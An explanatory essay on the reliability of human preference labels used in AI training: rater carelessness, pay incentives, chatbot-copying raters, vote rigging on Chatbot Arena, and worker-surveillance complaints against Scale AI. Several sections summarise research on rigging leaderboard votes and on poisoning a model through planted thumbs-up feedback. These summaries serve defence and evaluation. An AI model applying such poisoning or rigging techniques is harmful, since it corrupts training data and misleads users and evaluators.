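If attentive raters contradict themselves on 5% of items, δ is 0.1. A rater who reads everything makes the same choice on 95% of repeated items, and one who reads half of the items does so on 72.5%. About 30 repeated items are enough to tell them apart, compared with 940 for the expert. This check doesn't penalize unusual tastes, because the company compares each rater only with themselves.

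The method works less well on careless people who don't answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will do so both times and look attentive. So will someone who always clicks on the left, unless the software swaps the answers the second time. The saving also depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues assumed values for δ when they compared the two methods, so their results don't establish how often attentive people change their minds.

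### Carelessness or no opinion?

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion about. When asked again months later, they can change their answers almost at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens in preference data. They searched two datasets for raters who contradicted themselves.

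The first, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical answers to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues thought the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, including this one. In another 14, they thought the rater had made up a view on the spot. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that had only repeated the question. The last case seemed to involve a real but unsettled opinion.

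The researchers couldn't observe the raters, so they sorted the cases mainly by the content of the prompts and answers. Someone who scored greetings without reading them could also have given scores of 10, 50 and 100, so the largest category may include many cases of ordinary carelessness.

It is also unclear how common such contradictions are in PRISM. In the main text, raters' scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items (19.9%). In an appendix check with the same similarity threshold, the figure was 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%).

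The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), allows a better test of inattention. In it, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. Three pairs seemed to them to be the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

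Large differences occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and in 24% for the two reactor prompts. Someone who clicked at random points on the scale would produce a difference of more than 30 about 49% of the time, whatever the subject. The 5% rate therefore suggests that at most about one rater in ten clicked at random, which would explain only about 5 of the 24 percentage points on the reactor prompts.

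Most of the remaining 19 points probably came from people who read the prompts and reacted to the wording. Some may have seen a real difference, because the second reactor prompt mentions increasing the power output, which sounds like a more ordinary aim. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that contradictions persisted among raters who had passed attention checks.

They also report that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of the prompts. According to the appendix, they simulated panels of five raters, drawn first from everybody and then only from the more consistent half, and the majority changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two results, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, removing inconsistent raters changed the verdict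 on 11.3% of the prompts.

Even that figure would probably be lower for ordinary prompts, because Li and colleagues chose borderline cases. About 64% of their prompts were meant to fall in the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where a small change in who votes can easily reverse the result.

The researchers' measure of inconsistency can also make a lenient rater look unstable. They divided the variance of a rater's scores on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance they would expect from a random selection of that rater's scores. Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater each score 20 prompts, ten of them on a dangerous theme. The strict rater gives 100 to those ten and 0 to the rest, for a ratio of 0. The lenient rater gives 100 only to the worst five and 0 to everything else, for a ratio of about 1.4. Both might give exactly the same scores again next week, but the lenient rater's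 higher ratio counts as greater inconsistency.

This could partly explain why the more consistent half rated the prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. A company that dropped the less consistent half would get a stricter safety model, but not necessarily more careful labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

A company can tell careless raters from those with no opinion more directly by repeating both clear items and close calls. Someone who isn't reading will contradict themselves on both, while an attentive person with no opinion will do so mainly on the close calls. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and 20 other items between each item and its repeat. They also suggest an "unsure" button, so that raters without an opinion don't have to invent one. The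 company would need to watch how often each person uses it, because careless raters could also use it to get through a batch quickly.

### Paying for careful work

Part of a rater's pay can also depend on their answers to repeated items and gold questions. The simplest scheme is a bonus for everyone who reaches a pass mark. In the experiment with 90 raters, the bonus was half the basic pay. The researchers offered it to everyone, so the results don't show whether it made anyone more careful.

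A bonus gives raters no reason to do better than the pass mark requires. If a company checks more items, its test becomes more accurate, and a rater who used to leave a wide safety margin can relax a little and still expect to pass. Liu and colleagues compare this with pay that rises in proportion to the share of checked items the rater gets right. They ask how far each scheme falls short of what the company could achieve if it could see the rater's effort directly. With n checked items per rater, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to:

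- 1/√(n log n) for a bonus
- 1/n for proportional pay

Checking 200 items instead of 20 would cut the shortfall to about a quarter with a bonus and to a tenth with proportional pay. The comparison assumes that raters dislike uncertain pay and calculate how much effort to make. The gold-question paper favors a bonus because it lets the company set a clear minimum standard.

Either scheme would underpay some honest raters if it relied on repeated items. An attentive rater who changes their mind on a quarter of the close calls repeats 75% of their labels. By the formula above, a rater who usually has firm opinions but reads only 56% of the items would have the same repeat rate and get the same pay.

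### Paying raters who agree with each other

Another approach pays raters according to how their labels compare with other people's, so the company doesn't need an expert or a known answer. Economists call this peer prediction, after a method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005. Paying only for agreement would fail, because raters could all choose the left-hand response every time and collect full pay.

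Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a correction in 2013. For two raters, a simple version is:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

The second term compares one rater's click on one item with the other rater's click on an unrelated item. Suppose the better answer is on the left half the time, and each rater finds it 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of shared items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and match on 50% of unrelated ones, so they score 0.18 on average. Two people who always click left match 100% of the time in both cases and score 0, and people who toss coins also average 0. Raters earn money only if their agreement depends on the item's content.

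Colluding raters can defeat this by following the same rule, one that depends on the item but not on its quality. If two raters both choose the longer answer, they agree on every shared item. The longer answer is on the left half the time, so they match on 50% of unrelated items and score 0.5, nearly three times as much as the honest pair. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest effort earns raters the most, but their model leaves out clues, such as length, that every rater can see without effort.

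Random pairing protects the company from small groups of colluders. If ten colluders work among 10,000 raters, each has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compared with another. Random pairing doesn't protect the company if many raters adopt the same obvious rule, which they can do without speaking to each other.

The scheme is also unfair to honest people with unusual tastes. Suppose 80% of raters like long answers, 20% like short ones, and everyone picks their preferred kind 90% of the time. On items that pair a long answer with a short one, the majority score 0.19 on average and the minority score −0.19. The minority could earn more by pretending to like long answers, and the company would lose the information it was paying for.

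### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who copies a capable chatbot could pass every test described so far. The table assumes the software shuffles the order of the answers and swaps it when an item is repeated.

| What the rater does | Clear gold questions | Repeated close calls | Pay for agreeing with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | Fails | Fails | None |
| Always clicks left | Fails | Fails | None |
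| Always picks the longer answer | Fails if the longer answer is often worse | Passes | High if many others do the same |
| Reads carefully but has no opinion on close calls | Passes | Fails | None on close calls |
| Copies a chatbot | Passes | Passes if the chatbot is consistent | High if many others do the same |

Gold questions are especially weak against raters who use a chatbot. The method above selects the items on which a reward model is most certain, and a chatbot will probably find most of those easy too.

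Contractors on OpenAI projects seem to use chatbots fairly often. Cox, whose September 2026 article reported the dismissals, quotes one contractor who said that colleagues lost their jobs for it "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Contractors also post suspicious examples in their advice channels and ask whether they are AI-generated. According to one contractor, the answer is usually yes. We can't estimate a rate from these accounts, because people post only examples that look suspicious, and nobody knows how many chatbot users are never caught.

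Cox also obtained instructions for the contractors who review other people's work. The document forbids them to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because "They are not reliable". Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They must look for an overall pattern rather than a single clue, with signs including repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, and very fast work. They must not tell people why they are under suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

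In the best-known measurement of AI use by crowdworkers, from 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran the summaries through a classifier. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the estimate was about 30% when workers had no instructions about using AI. Asking them not to use AI and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

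Those figures are old for such a fast-changing technology, and they describe written answers. More recent research also concentrates on writing. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (2026), a survey of researchers, reserved its detailed questions about AI use for those who had collected free-text responses.

Writing a summary takes several minutes, so a chatbot saves a lot of work. It can also save work for a rater choosing between two answers. The choice takes one click, but reading the answers may take several minutes, and the rater can paste both into a chatbot in seconds. Raters are probably most tempted to do this with long or technical answers, where companies most need a careful human opinion.

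### When strangers look like one person

People who use the same chatbot can give nearly identical labels without knowing one another. Suppose that on each close call, a chatbot picks one response 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time when different people ask. Two raters who copy it would agree on about 90% of close calls, compared with 50% for two honest raters. On 100 close calls, they would almost always pass the threshold of 80 agreements that points to a single rater behind two accounts.

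If 1,000 of a project's 10,000 raters did this, they would form about half a million matching pairs. The company might mistake them for an enormous ring of Sybil accounts. Account checks should correct this mistake, because the raters would have their own devices and bank accounts and would often work at the same time.

Mistaking raters who each rely on a chatbot for accounts controlled by one person hardly matters for training, since a thousand copies of a chatbot's choice do as much harm as a thousand accounts under one person's control. But it matters a great deal for the company's response, because searching for a ringleader would waste time. The company would do better to make the task less tedious or stop paying for human labels that it could get from a chatbot for almost nothing.

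A company could look for raters who copy a chatbot by having popular chatbots judge the same pairs. Suppose it gives a rater ten pairs on which people split evenly but one chatbot nearly always makes the same choice. Someone who copies that chatbot has a 91% chance of matching it at least nine times. An honest rater has about a 1% chance, so checking 10,000 honest raters would flag about 107 of them. More would match if they tended to choose the same kinds of answers as the chatbot, such as long ones. Raters can also switch to another chatbot or a newer version, so the company would have to keep updating the comparison.

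### Why written reasons help

Most of the signs that reviewers are told to look for don't help with a bare preference label, which has no vocabulary or punctuation. The only sign left is how fast the rater works, and they can hide that by waiting before clicking.

Asking raters to explain their choice in a sentence gives a reviewer more evidence. If a rater writes that draft A mentions the dead man's garden, the reviewer can check whether it does. Raters who click at random would have to read the letters or invent a reason. A chatbot can produce a plausible reason, but raters who paste in its explanations may repeat the same phrases across dozens of items. Monitoring software can also record whether they typed the text or pasted it.

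Raters' written reasons also reveal honest disagreements that repeated items can't. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would repeat their own labels a month later. From their clicks alone, the company would see only that the two disagree, and might suspect one of them of carelessness. If each wrote a sentence explaining their choice, the company would see that the instructions needed to define "helpful" more clearly.

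The company has to pay for the time raters spend on explanations, so it makes sense to request them for only some items. The most useful items to ask about are probably those on which a rater has contradicted an earlier choice or repeatedly differs from everybody else. The company shouldn't announce these items in advance, or a careless rater could be careful only on those.

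## What happens where anyone may vote on chatbot answers?

An AI company can test paid raters because it chooses the items they see and controls their pay. A website that asks the public to compare chatbots has neither kind of control, because visitors write their own prompts and vote for free. Some may also want a particular company's model to win. Visitors' preference labels are much more like upvotes than paid raters' labels are.

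The best-known site of this kind opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It started as an academic side project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has since become a company, according to Contrary Research.

### From blind votes to a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types a prompt and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for one of them, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models they were. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model a score, and ranks the models by score.

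Most votes seem to be sincere and fairly careful. Graduate students checked a sample of comparisons and agreed with the public 73% to 83% of the time. Two students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

Arena's April 2026 policy says the site publishes part of its data. When a company tests an unreleased model on the site, Arena also gives the company conversation data to help improve the model. The policy does not mention a price. If a company trains on votes from the site, a fake vote could affect a model as well as its public rank.

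### The site's test for unusual voters

Hardly any two visitors write the same prompt, so the site cannot compare their answers on overlap items. But many people vote on the same pair of models, and Chiang and colleagues built a test on that. For each vote, the software calculates a number p, which is roughly the share of earlier voters on that pair who made the same choice. It then combines a voter's results:

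M = −2 × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Unusual choices have a low p, which raises M. The software checks M at five random points in a voter's first 100 votes, so nobody can prepare for the checks.

The researchers tried this test on 25 anomalous users and 25 normal ones. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one normal user. They report a true positive rate of 90%, but the test caught only 52% of the anomalous users. The 90% figure matches the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14). The researchers had picked the anomalous users for their repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as typing "hi" 100 times, so the trial is weak evidence of whether the test would catch someone who writes sensible prompts and always votes for a favourite model.

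In the published formula, a vote for whichever model comes first in the pair always has a p of 1, so only votes for the second model can look unusual. If a person cast 100 votes, all for second models that had won just 30% of earlier comparisons with the same opponent, M would reach 241, still slightly below the threshold of 243. Few people cast that many votes. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 243,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

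*SciArena* (2025), a voting site for answers based on scientific papers, adopted the same test.

### How many fake votes would move a model?

Two studies from 2025 replayed about 1.7 million past votes offline and added fake ones, without affecting the live ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model appears. The attacker has to recognise the model from its answer, which the researchers did with more than 95% accuracy for most models.

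Min, Pang and colleagues showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting on other models. A model's rank depends on its rivals' scores, so a vote for B over C can lift A past C. When the simulated attacker used every comparison to help the target model, 20,000 votes moved it up about ten places, compared with four places when the attacker voted only on the target.

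Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, ran similar simulations on a smaller set of votes.

| Simulation | Past votes | Fake votes | Comparisons needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, a top model | 1.7 million | 3,127 | 206,000 | From 5th place to 1st |
| Huang and colleagues, a weak model | 1.7 million | 381 | 24,000 | From 129th place to 125th |
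| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | 20,000 | Up about 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up 20 places at most |

The figures depend heavily on where a model starts. In several of Min and colleagues' tests, the target started in 92nd place. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a tight cluster are the easiest to move, because a small rise in score takes them past several rivals. The last two rows also apply only if the attacker always knows which models are answering. When Min and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 25 models, in which software had to identify the ones answering, the average gain fell to between three and five places.

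In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, moving a chatbot up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's main text ranking now has more than five million votes, so the same gain there might take about 100,000. Its rankings for coding and search have only about 100,000 votes each, so they are much easier to manipulate.

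Fleisig and colleagues also changed models' rankings without any false votes. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when they added comparisons in Hungarian, a language it did well in. A real attacker could ask many questions in Hungarian and vote sincerely. Each vote would be genuine, but the ranking would still be misleading. The site could reduce the problem by giving each language or subject a fixed weight, however many votes it attracts.

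### What the defences cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack by adding up the costs of the accounts, the individual actions, and the software that recognises the target model. With no defences, the total was about $440, nearly all of it for the software.

Requiring a login and limiting each account's activity forces an attacker to obtain more accounts. With a limit of 100 comparisons per account, the 206,000 comparisons in the table would take 2,060 accounts. That adds only $206 at 10 cents per account, the average price of a phone verification for X. Making each action more expensive works much better. If the site ignored prompts that somebody had already used, the attacker would need new prompts and newly trained software, which the researchers estimate would cost about $2.20 per action, or more than $450,000 for the same attack. This defence would fail against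 a model whose answers carry a hidden mark that the attacker can recognise.

Huang and colleagues looked for odd voting patterns and could detect an attacker who voted at random on other models, but not one who followed the public ranking on those comparisons. They suggest publishing slightly altered scores to help detect attackers who copy the ranking. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the published ranking less accurate.

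Min and colleagues found that suspending people who keep repeating the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest kind of attack. A pattern detector worked against their own attack, which uses every comparison, until attackers cast about a fifth of their votes normally. The detector then caught only 20% of attackers, and the attack kept more than 85% of its gain.

They also tried discarding votes against a strong favourite. At the strictest setting, the target still rose six or seven places. If a favourite wins just over 70% of the honest votes against another model, that setting would also discard the remaining votes, nearly 30%, and the favourite would appear to win every time.

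According to Huang and colleagues, Arena had bot protection, limits on activity and checks for malicious users before they contacted it in August 2024. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots, when they published. Arena's 2026 policy covers how the site chooses and ranks models but not its measures against vote fraud.

### Has anyone done it?

The clearest live test is a small one reported in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024). On 13 October 2024, the researchers used a script to send 100 queries to Chatbot Arena and submitted a preference vote, getting past two bot checks. The test does not establish that the vote counted, because a site can accept a vote and leave it out of the ranking without telling the voter.

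In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said in a note in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. Nobody appears to have published proof of a successful attempt since. An anonymous forum user claimed to have moved the ranking with a script and to have won thousands of dollars by betting on it. The site disputed that the script would have got past its defences, and the public evidence does not show who was right.

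Betting markets give people a financial motive to manipulate these votes. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* puts trading on the November 2026 markets at about $1.95 million across two betting venues. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) lists a market whose rules use the voting site's leaderboard to decide the winner. The security company Castle points out in *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* that a bettor could profit from inflating an AI model's rank without any connection to its maker.

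Such bets often depend only on which model ranks first. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, an attacker moved the second-placed model into first with 696 votes, but had to go through 45,000 comparisons to cast them. Trading volume is a poor guide to what a cheat could win, since the same money may change hands many times and a large bet would shift the odds.

The best-documented distortion of the ranking came from private testing, not fake votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that one company had privately tested 27 versions of a model before releasing one that ranked second on the leaderboard. Because every score contains some luck, the highest score among 27 equally good versions would be about two standard errors too high on average, even if every voter was honest. Arena replied that its rules let any company test several versions. Its current policy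 marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, which should remove most of this luck.

### Thumbs up from ordinary users

Many chatbots have buttons for approving or disapproving of an answer, and some companies train on the results. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a user with no special access could plant false information this way. The user can write prompts and rate answers, but the model writes every answer. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a true statement and sometimes a false one, and approves only the false one.

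The researchers simulated this feedback and trained small open models on it. In a typical test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were planted and the rest were ordinary feedback. One aim was to make a model treat an invented African animal, called a wag, as real. When given two statements to choose between, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and up to 65% of the time afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

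The result was very different when the researchers asked open questions, such as what a wag was. With ordinary amounts of planted data, the model went back to its original answer. Even when half of 10,000 examples were planted, false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, with the planted flaw appearing in 60% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. The effect was also much weaker with direct preference optimization, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers.

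Adding honest feedback offered little protection in the multiple-choice tests. With 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. As with other directed labels, the effect depends on the share of fakes among ratings on the targeted subject, so ordinary users' ratings of poems and recipes do not correct a false claim about the stock market.

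Hillel and colleagues assumed that the company would train directly on the planted feedback, and they could not test the safeguards of commercial chatbots. GPT-5 produced the planted text 43% of the time when they asked it in this way, but they did not train it on the feedback. A company would also have a good chance of noticing 200 prompts that all dictate the same false sentence. It could exclude ratings of answers whose wording the user had supplied, and would lose little honest feedback.

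### Which signs of an upvote campaign return

A shared target is again useful evidence. Anyone who wants to plant a claim through thumbs-up ratings has to keep returning to it, so a company can search for groups of accounts that approve the same unusual statement. On Arena, the accounts favor the same model, which may not appear in most of the comparisons they vote on. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always help one model, directly or indirectly, because a normal voter's choices should sometimes hurt it. An attacker can weaken this signal by spreading the votes over many accounts.

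Bursts of votes are weaker evidence, because Chiang and colleagues saw voting rise whenever the site added models or updated the ranking. A burst that favours one model shortly before a bet closes would be more suspicious, because bettors have a deadline, as did the clients who ordered votes for a contest.

Cheap accounts matter more here than in paid rating, because a fake voter has no future wages to lose. As on social networks, the site needs to cancel an account's past votes when it closes the account.

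Arena's main advantage over Reddit is that it chooses the models in each comparison at random, whereas a client on Reddit can send every worker straight to one post. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the target model appeared in about one comparison in 66, and moving the fifth-placed model to the top took 206,000 comparisons. If a client paid workers 11 cents per comparison, roughly the average price of a like in Héder's catalogue, that would cost about $22,700, compared with $10 for the average Reddit campaign.

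Blind pairing adds less protection because software can often identify the models. Voters can also choose prompts that suit their favourite model, which a paid rater with assigned items cannot do.

Thumbs-up buttons have neither protection. Users know which company's chatbot they are rating, choose the subject themselves and can return to it as often as they like. A company that trains on these ratings could cap how much a small group of users contributes, as Bursztein advises for spam filters. It should also limit the combined contribution of all accounts on any single claim.

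## How often would fraud checks accuse honest raters, and what should follow?

Most paid raters are probably honest, so a company that checks all of them will accuse some honest people even if its check is very accurate.

Suppose 3% of a project's 10,000 raters are fraudulent, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. These figures are invented because nobody has published real ones.

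| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Honest | 194 | 9,506 | 9,700 |
| Total | 464 | 9,536 | 10,000 |

The check is right about nearly 98% of the raters, yet 42% of the people it flags (194 of 464) are honest.

That percentage depends on how common fraud is. With the same check, 17% of the flagged raters would be honest if 10% of all raters were fraudulent, and 82% would be if 0.5% were. A company that doesn't know its fraud rate therefore can't tell how likely a flagged rater is to be honest.

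Repeating the check would accuse more honest raters. If the company ran it every month, and each honest rater had an independent 2% chance of failing each time, about 22% of them would fail at least once in a year. In practice, the same people would probably fail repeatedly, so fewer than 22% would face accusations, but they would face several each.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the company adds a second check with the same error rates and acts only against raters who fail both. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, 243 fraudulent raters and about four honest ones fail both, so fewer than 2% of the accused are honest. The company misses 57 fraudulent raters instead of 30. If it acted against anyone who failed either check, it would catch 297 fraudulent raters but also accuse 384 honest ones.

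The improvement mostly disappears if both checks tend to flag the same honest raters. For example, one check might flag accounts that share an internet address, and the other might flag accounts that suddenly move to a new network. An honest student who moves into a university residence could fail both. If 80% of the honest raters who fail the first check also fail the second, about 155 honest raters are accused along with the 243 fraudulent ones, so 39% of the accused are still honest.

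It would be better to combine an address check with a test of the labels, since a shared network doesn't make two strangers choose the same answers. Even these checks aren't fully independent, because a married couple may share both a connection and a sense of humour. The company can test for this by running both checks on raters it knows to be honest and seeing whether those who fail one are more likely to fail the other.

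### Honest people who look suspicious

Some honest raters are much more likely than others to fail a check.

| Honest rater | What looks wrong | What could clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Sisters with one laptop | Two accounts on one device | A video call with both |
| People in a shared office | Many accounts at one address | Separate devices in use at the same time |
| A traveller | A sudden change of country | The same laptop and typing rhythm as before |
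| Someone on a mobile network | An address that keeps changing, or that many customers share | The same phone each time |
| A fast expert | Very little time per item | Correct answers to hard gold questions |
| Someone with unusual tastes | Frequent disagreement with other raters | The same choices on repeated items |

A company's own incentives can make honest raters look suspicious. Bot Mutiny cites Thomas Le Bonniec, a researcher who studied Outlier for two years, as saying that the site offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A rater who slept for eight of those hours would have less than five minutes per task. Working that fast could look like carelessness, and working such long hours could look like several people sharing an account.

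Tight deadlines can have a similar effect. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Thirty-four percent of respondents had a disability, but only three out of 42 had an accommodation at work. Someone who dictates text or uses other assistive software may produce unusual typing and mouse movements. The organisers recruited partly through social media and workers' networks, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented.

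Wrongly removing raters with minority views also damages the data. Suppose 70% of honest raters always prefer long answers and 30% always prefer short ones, and a check for unusual voting removes half of the raters who prefer short answers and 2% of the others. Support for long answers among the remaining raters rises to 82%, and the reward model learns a much stronger preference than people have.

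If the company measures quality by agreement, it might mistake the removals for an improvement, because two randomly chosen raters agreed 58% of the time before them and 71% afterwards. The remaining people who like short answers will also look even more unusual in the next check. Filtering raters by consistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, carries a similar risk.

### The complaints against Scale AI

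A company can often clear an honest rater by collecting more data about them, but this raises privacy concerns. On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) describes Outlier's identity checks as an invasive condition of earning money.

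Each complaint concerns one worker, as Rijo explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead. noyb filed one complaint each with the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands, and two in Austria.

The first grievance is tracking. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that one Dutch complainant's recorded network traffic showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and five other services. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that a tracker called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. The research group DiPLab found that such records could be rebuilt into a video of a whole work session, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters report.

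noyb also objects that Outlier repeats its face and ID checks without explanation. Its third grievance is that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no answer.

Scale AI rejected the allegations as "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters on 28 October. According to EconoTimes, the company cited workers' consent and said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. Scale also said workers switch on its separate screen recorder themselves. Regulators had not ruled on the complaints by early November.

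However, Popular AI points out that in Outlier's monitoring notice of August 2026, Scale gives "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal basis for the screen recorder. This GDPR ground requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights. Workers may refuse monitoring, but they then can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

Fraud prevention justifies some of this data collection better than the rest. A labelling company needs to recognise a rater's laptop to find duplicate accounts, but it doesn't need to tell LinkedIn or Facebook which page the rater has open. If noyb is right about the advertising trackers, Scale could probably remove them without weakening its fraud checks. The problem may extend beyond Outlier, as researchers at Northeastern University found that all nine workplace monitoring platforms they tested shared identifying data about workers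 with other companies.

### Suspensions without reasons

Workers who can't see their data will struggle to contest a decision based on it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker in India who compared pairs of model answers for Outlier for about five hours a day over three days. The worker had earned roughly $20 to $30 when Outlier sent an email alleging a breach of policy and suspended the account. The worker says Outlier did not pay them or properly answer their questions.

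Outlier didn't answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about unpaid wages, so only the worker's side is public. The worker may have broken a rule, but the email didn't identify which one, so neither an honest worker nor a journalist could check the accusation. The contractor whom Handshake AI suspended had a similar problem because they received a list of rules they might have broken.

Larger disputes are also hard to settle from outside. Remotasks' parent company told AFP that it had closed Kenyan workers' accounts for breaking its rules and paid for every completed task. The workers say the company cut them off without paying what it owed. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work* cites a workers' rights group that knew of at least dozens of people suddenly locked out of Mechanical Turk, some with money still in their accounts. These reports show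 that people lose work without an explanation they can use, but not how many of those people are honest.

Automated monitoring could make such cases more common. Popular AI reports that Outlier's screen recorder takes an image about once a minute, and that automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Someone who works 20 hours a week for 50 weeks would generate about 60,000 images. If the software wrongly flagged one image in 100,000 (an invented rate) and its errors were independent, that person would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. A human should therefore look at the image before the company suspends anyone.

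Companies have a reason to keep some details secret. The instructions Cox obtained forbid reviewers to tell contractors what raised suspicion, because knowing this would help people hide their use of AI. But a company could tell a rater that it suspects someone else has used their account, and ask for a reply, without revealing which signal it noticed. Under the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive, member states must require platforms to have a human decide on suspensions, give written reasons, and review the decision if the worker asks, but those rules don't protect a rater in India or Kenya.

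Going to court is difficult too. Few people would sue alone over $30, and one crowdwork platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action, according to an Intercept Brasil investigation cited by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation.

### Separate decisions about the labels and the person

A company needs much stronger evidence to close a rater's account than to leave the account's labels out of training. If it leaves out some honest labels, it loses a little data, but if it closes an honest person's account, that person can lose their income. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 45% of workers had no other job.

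| Response | Cost if the rater is honest | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Set the labels aside | A temporary loss of data | The rater can continue to submit fake labels |
| Relabel a sample | A second payment for those items | A skilled worker on a rented account passes |
| Reduce the labels' weight | An honest opinion counts for less | A large group still has influence |
| Ask the rater to verify | Time, and more personal data | The owner of a rented account can cooperate |
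| Close the account | Lost income, and a good rater gone | The person may buy another account |

In the opening example, a flag has a 58% chance of being right. That is enough reason to keep the flagged rater's labels out of the next training run until someone has looked at them. If all 10,000 raters gave 300 labels each, the company would set aside 139,200 labels, or less than 5% of the total.

It could then ask trusted raters to relabel 20 clear items from each flagged account. If a careful rater matches the new label on 95% of such items, then with a pass mark of 16 out of 20, more than 99% of careful raters would pass, as would fewer than 1% of those who answer at random. This takes 9,280 new labels, a fifteenth of the number set aside.

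Reducing the weight of votes is useful when the company suspects a group of accounts but can't prove fraud. Suppose 100 honest raters split 55 to 45 in favour of answer A, and 12 linked accounts all choose B. B wins by 57 to 55. If the company gives the linked accounts half weight, A wins by 55 to 51. If the 12 accounts turn out to belong to honest people, their votes still counted at half weight.

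The two decisions can also go in opposite directions. The teacher who works under a cousin's name has broken the rules, but the company could keep the teacher's labels for tasks where background doesn't matter. Someone who reads carefully but has no opinion on close calls has done nothing wrong, but their labels on those items may be useless. If an owner sold an account in June, its earlier labels may still be good.

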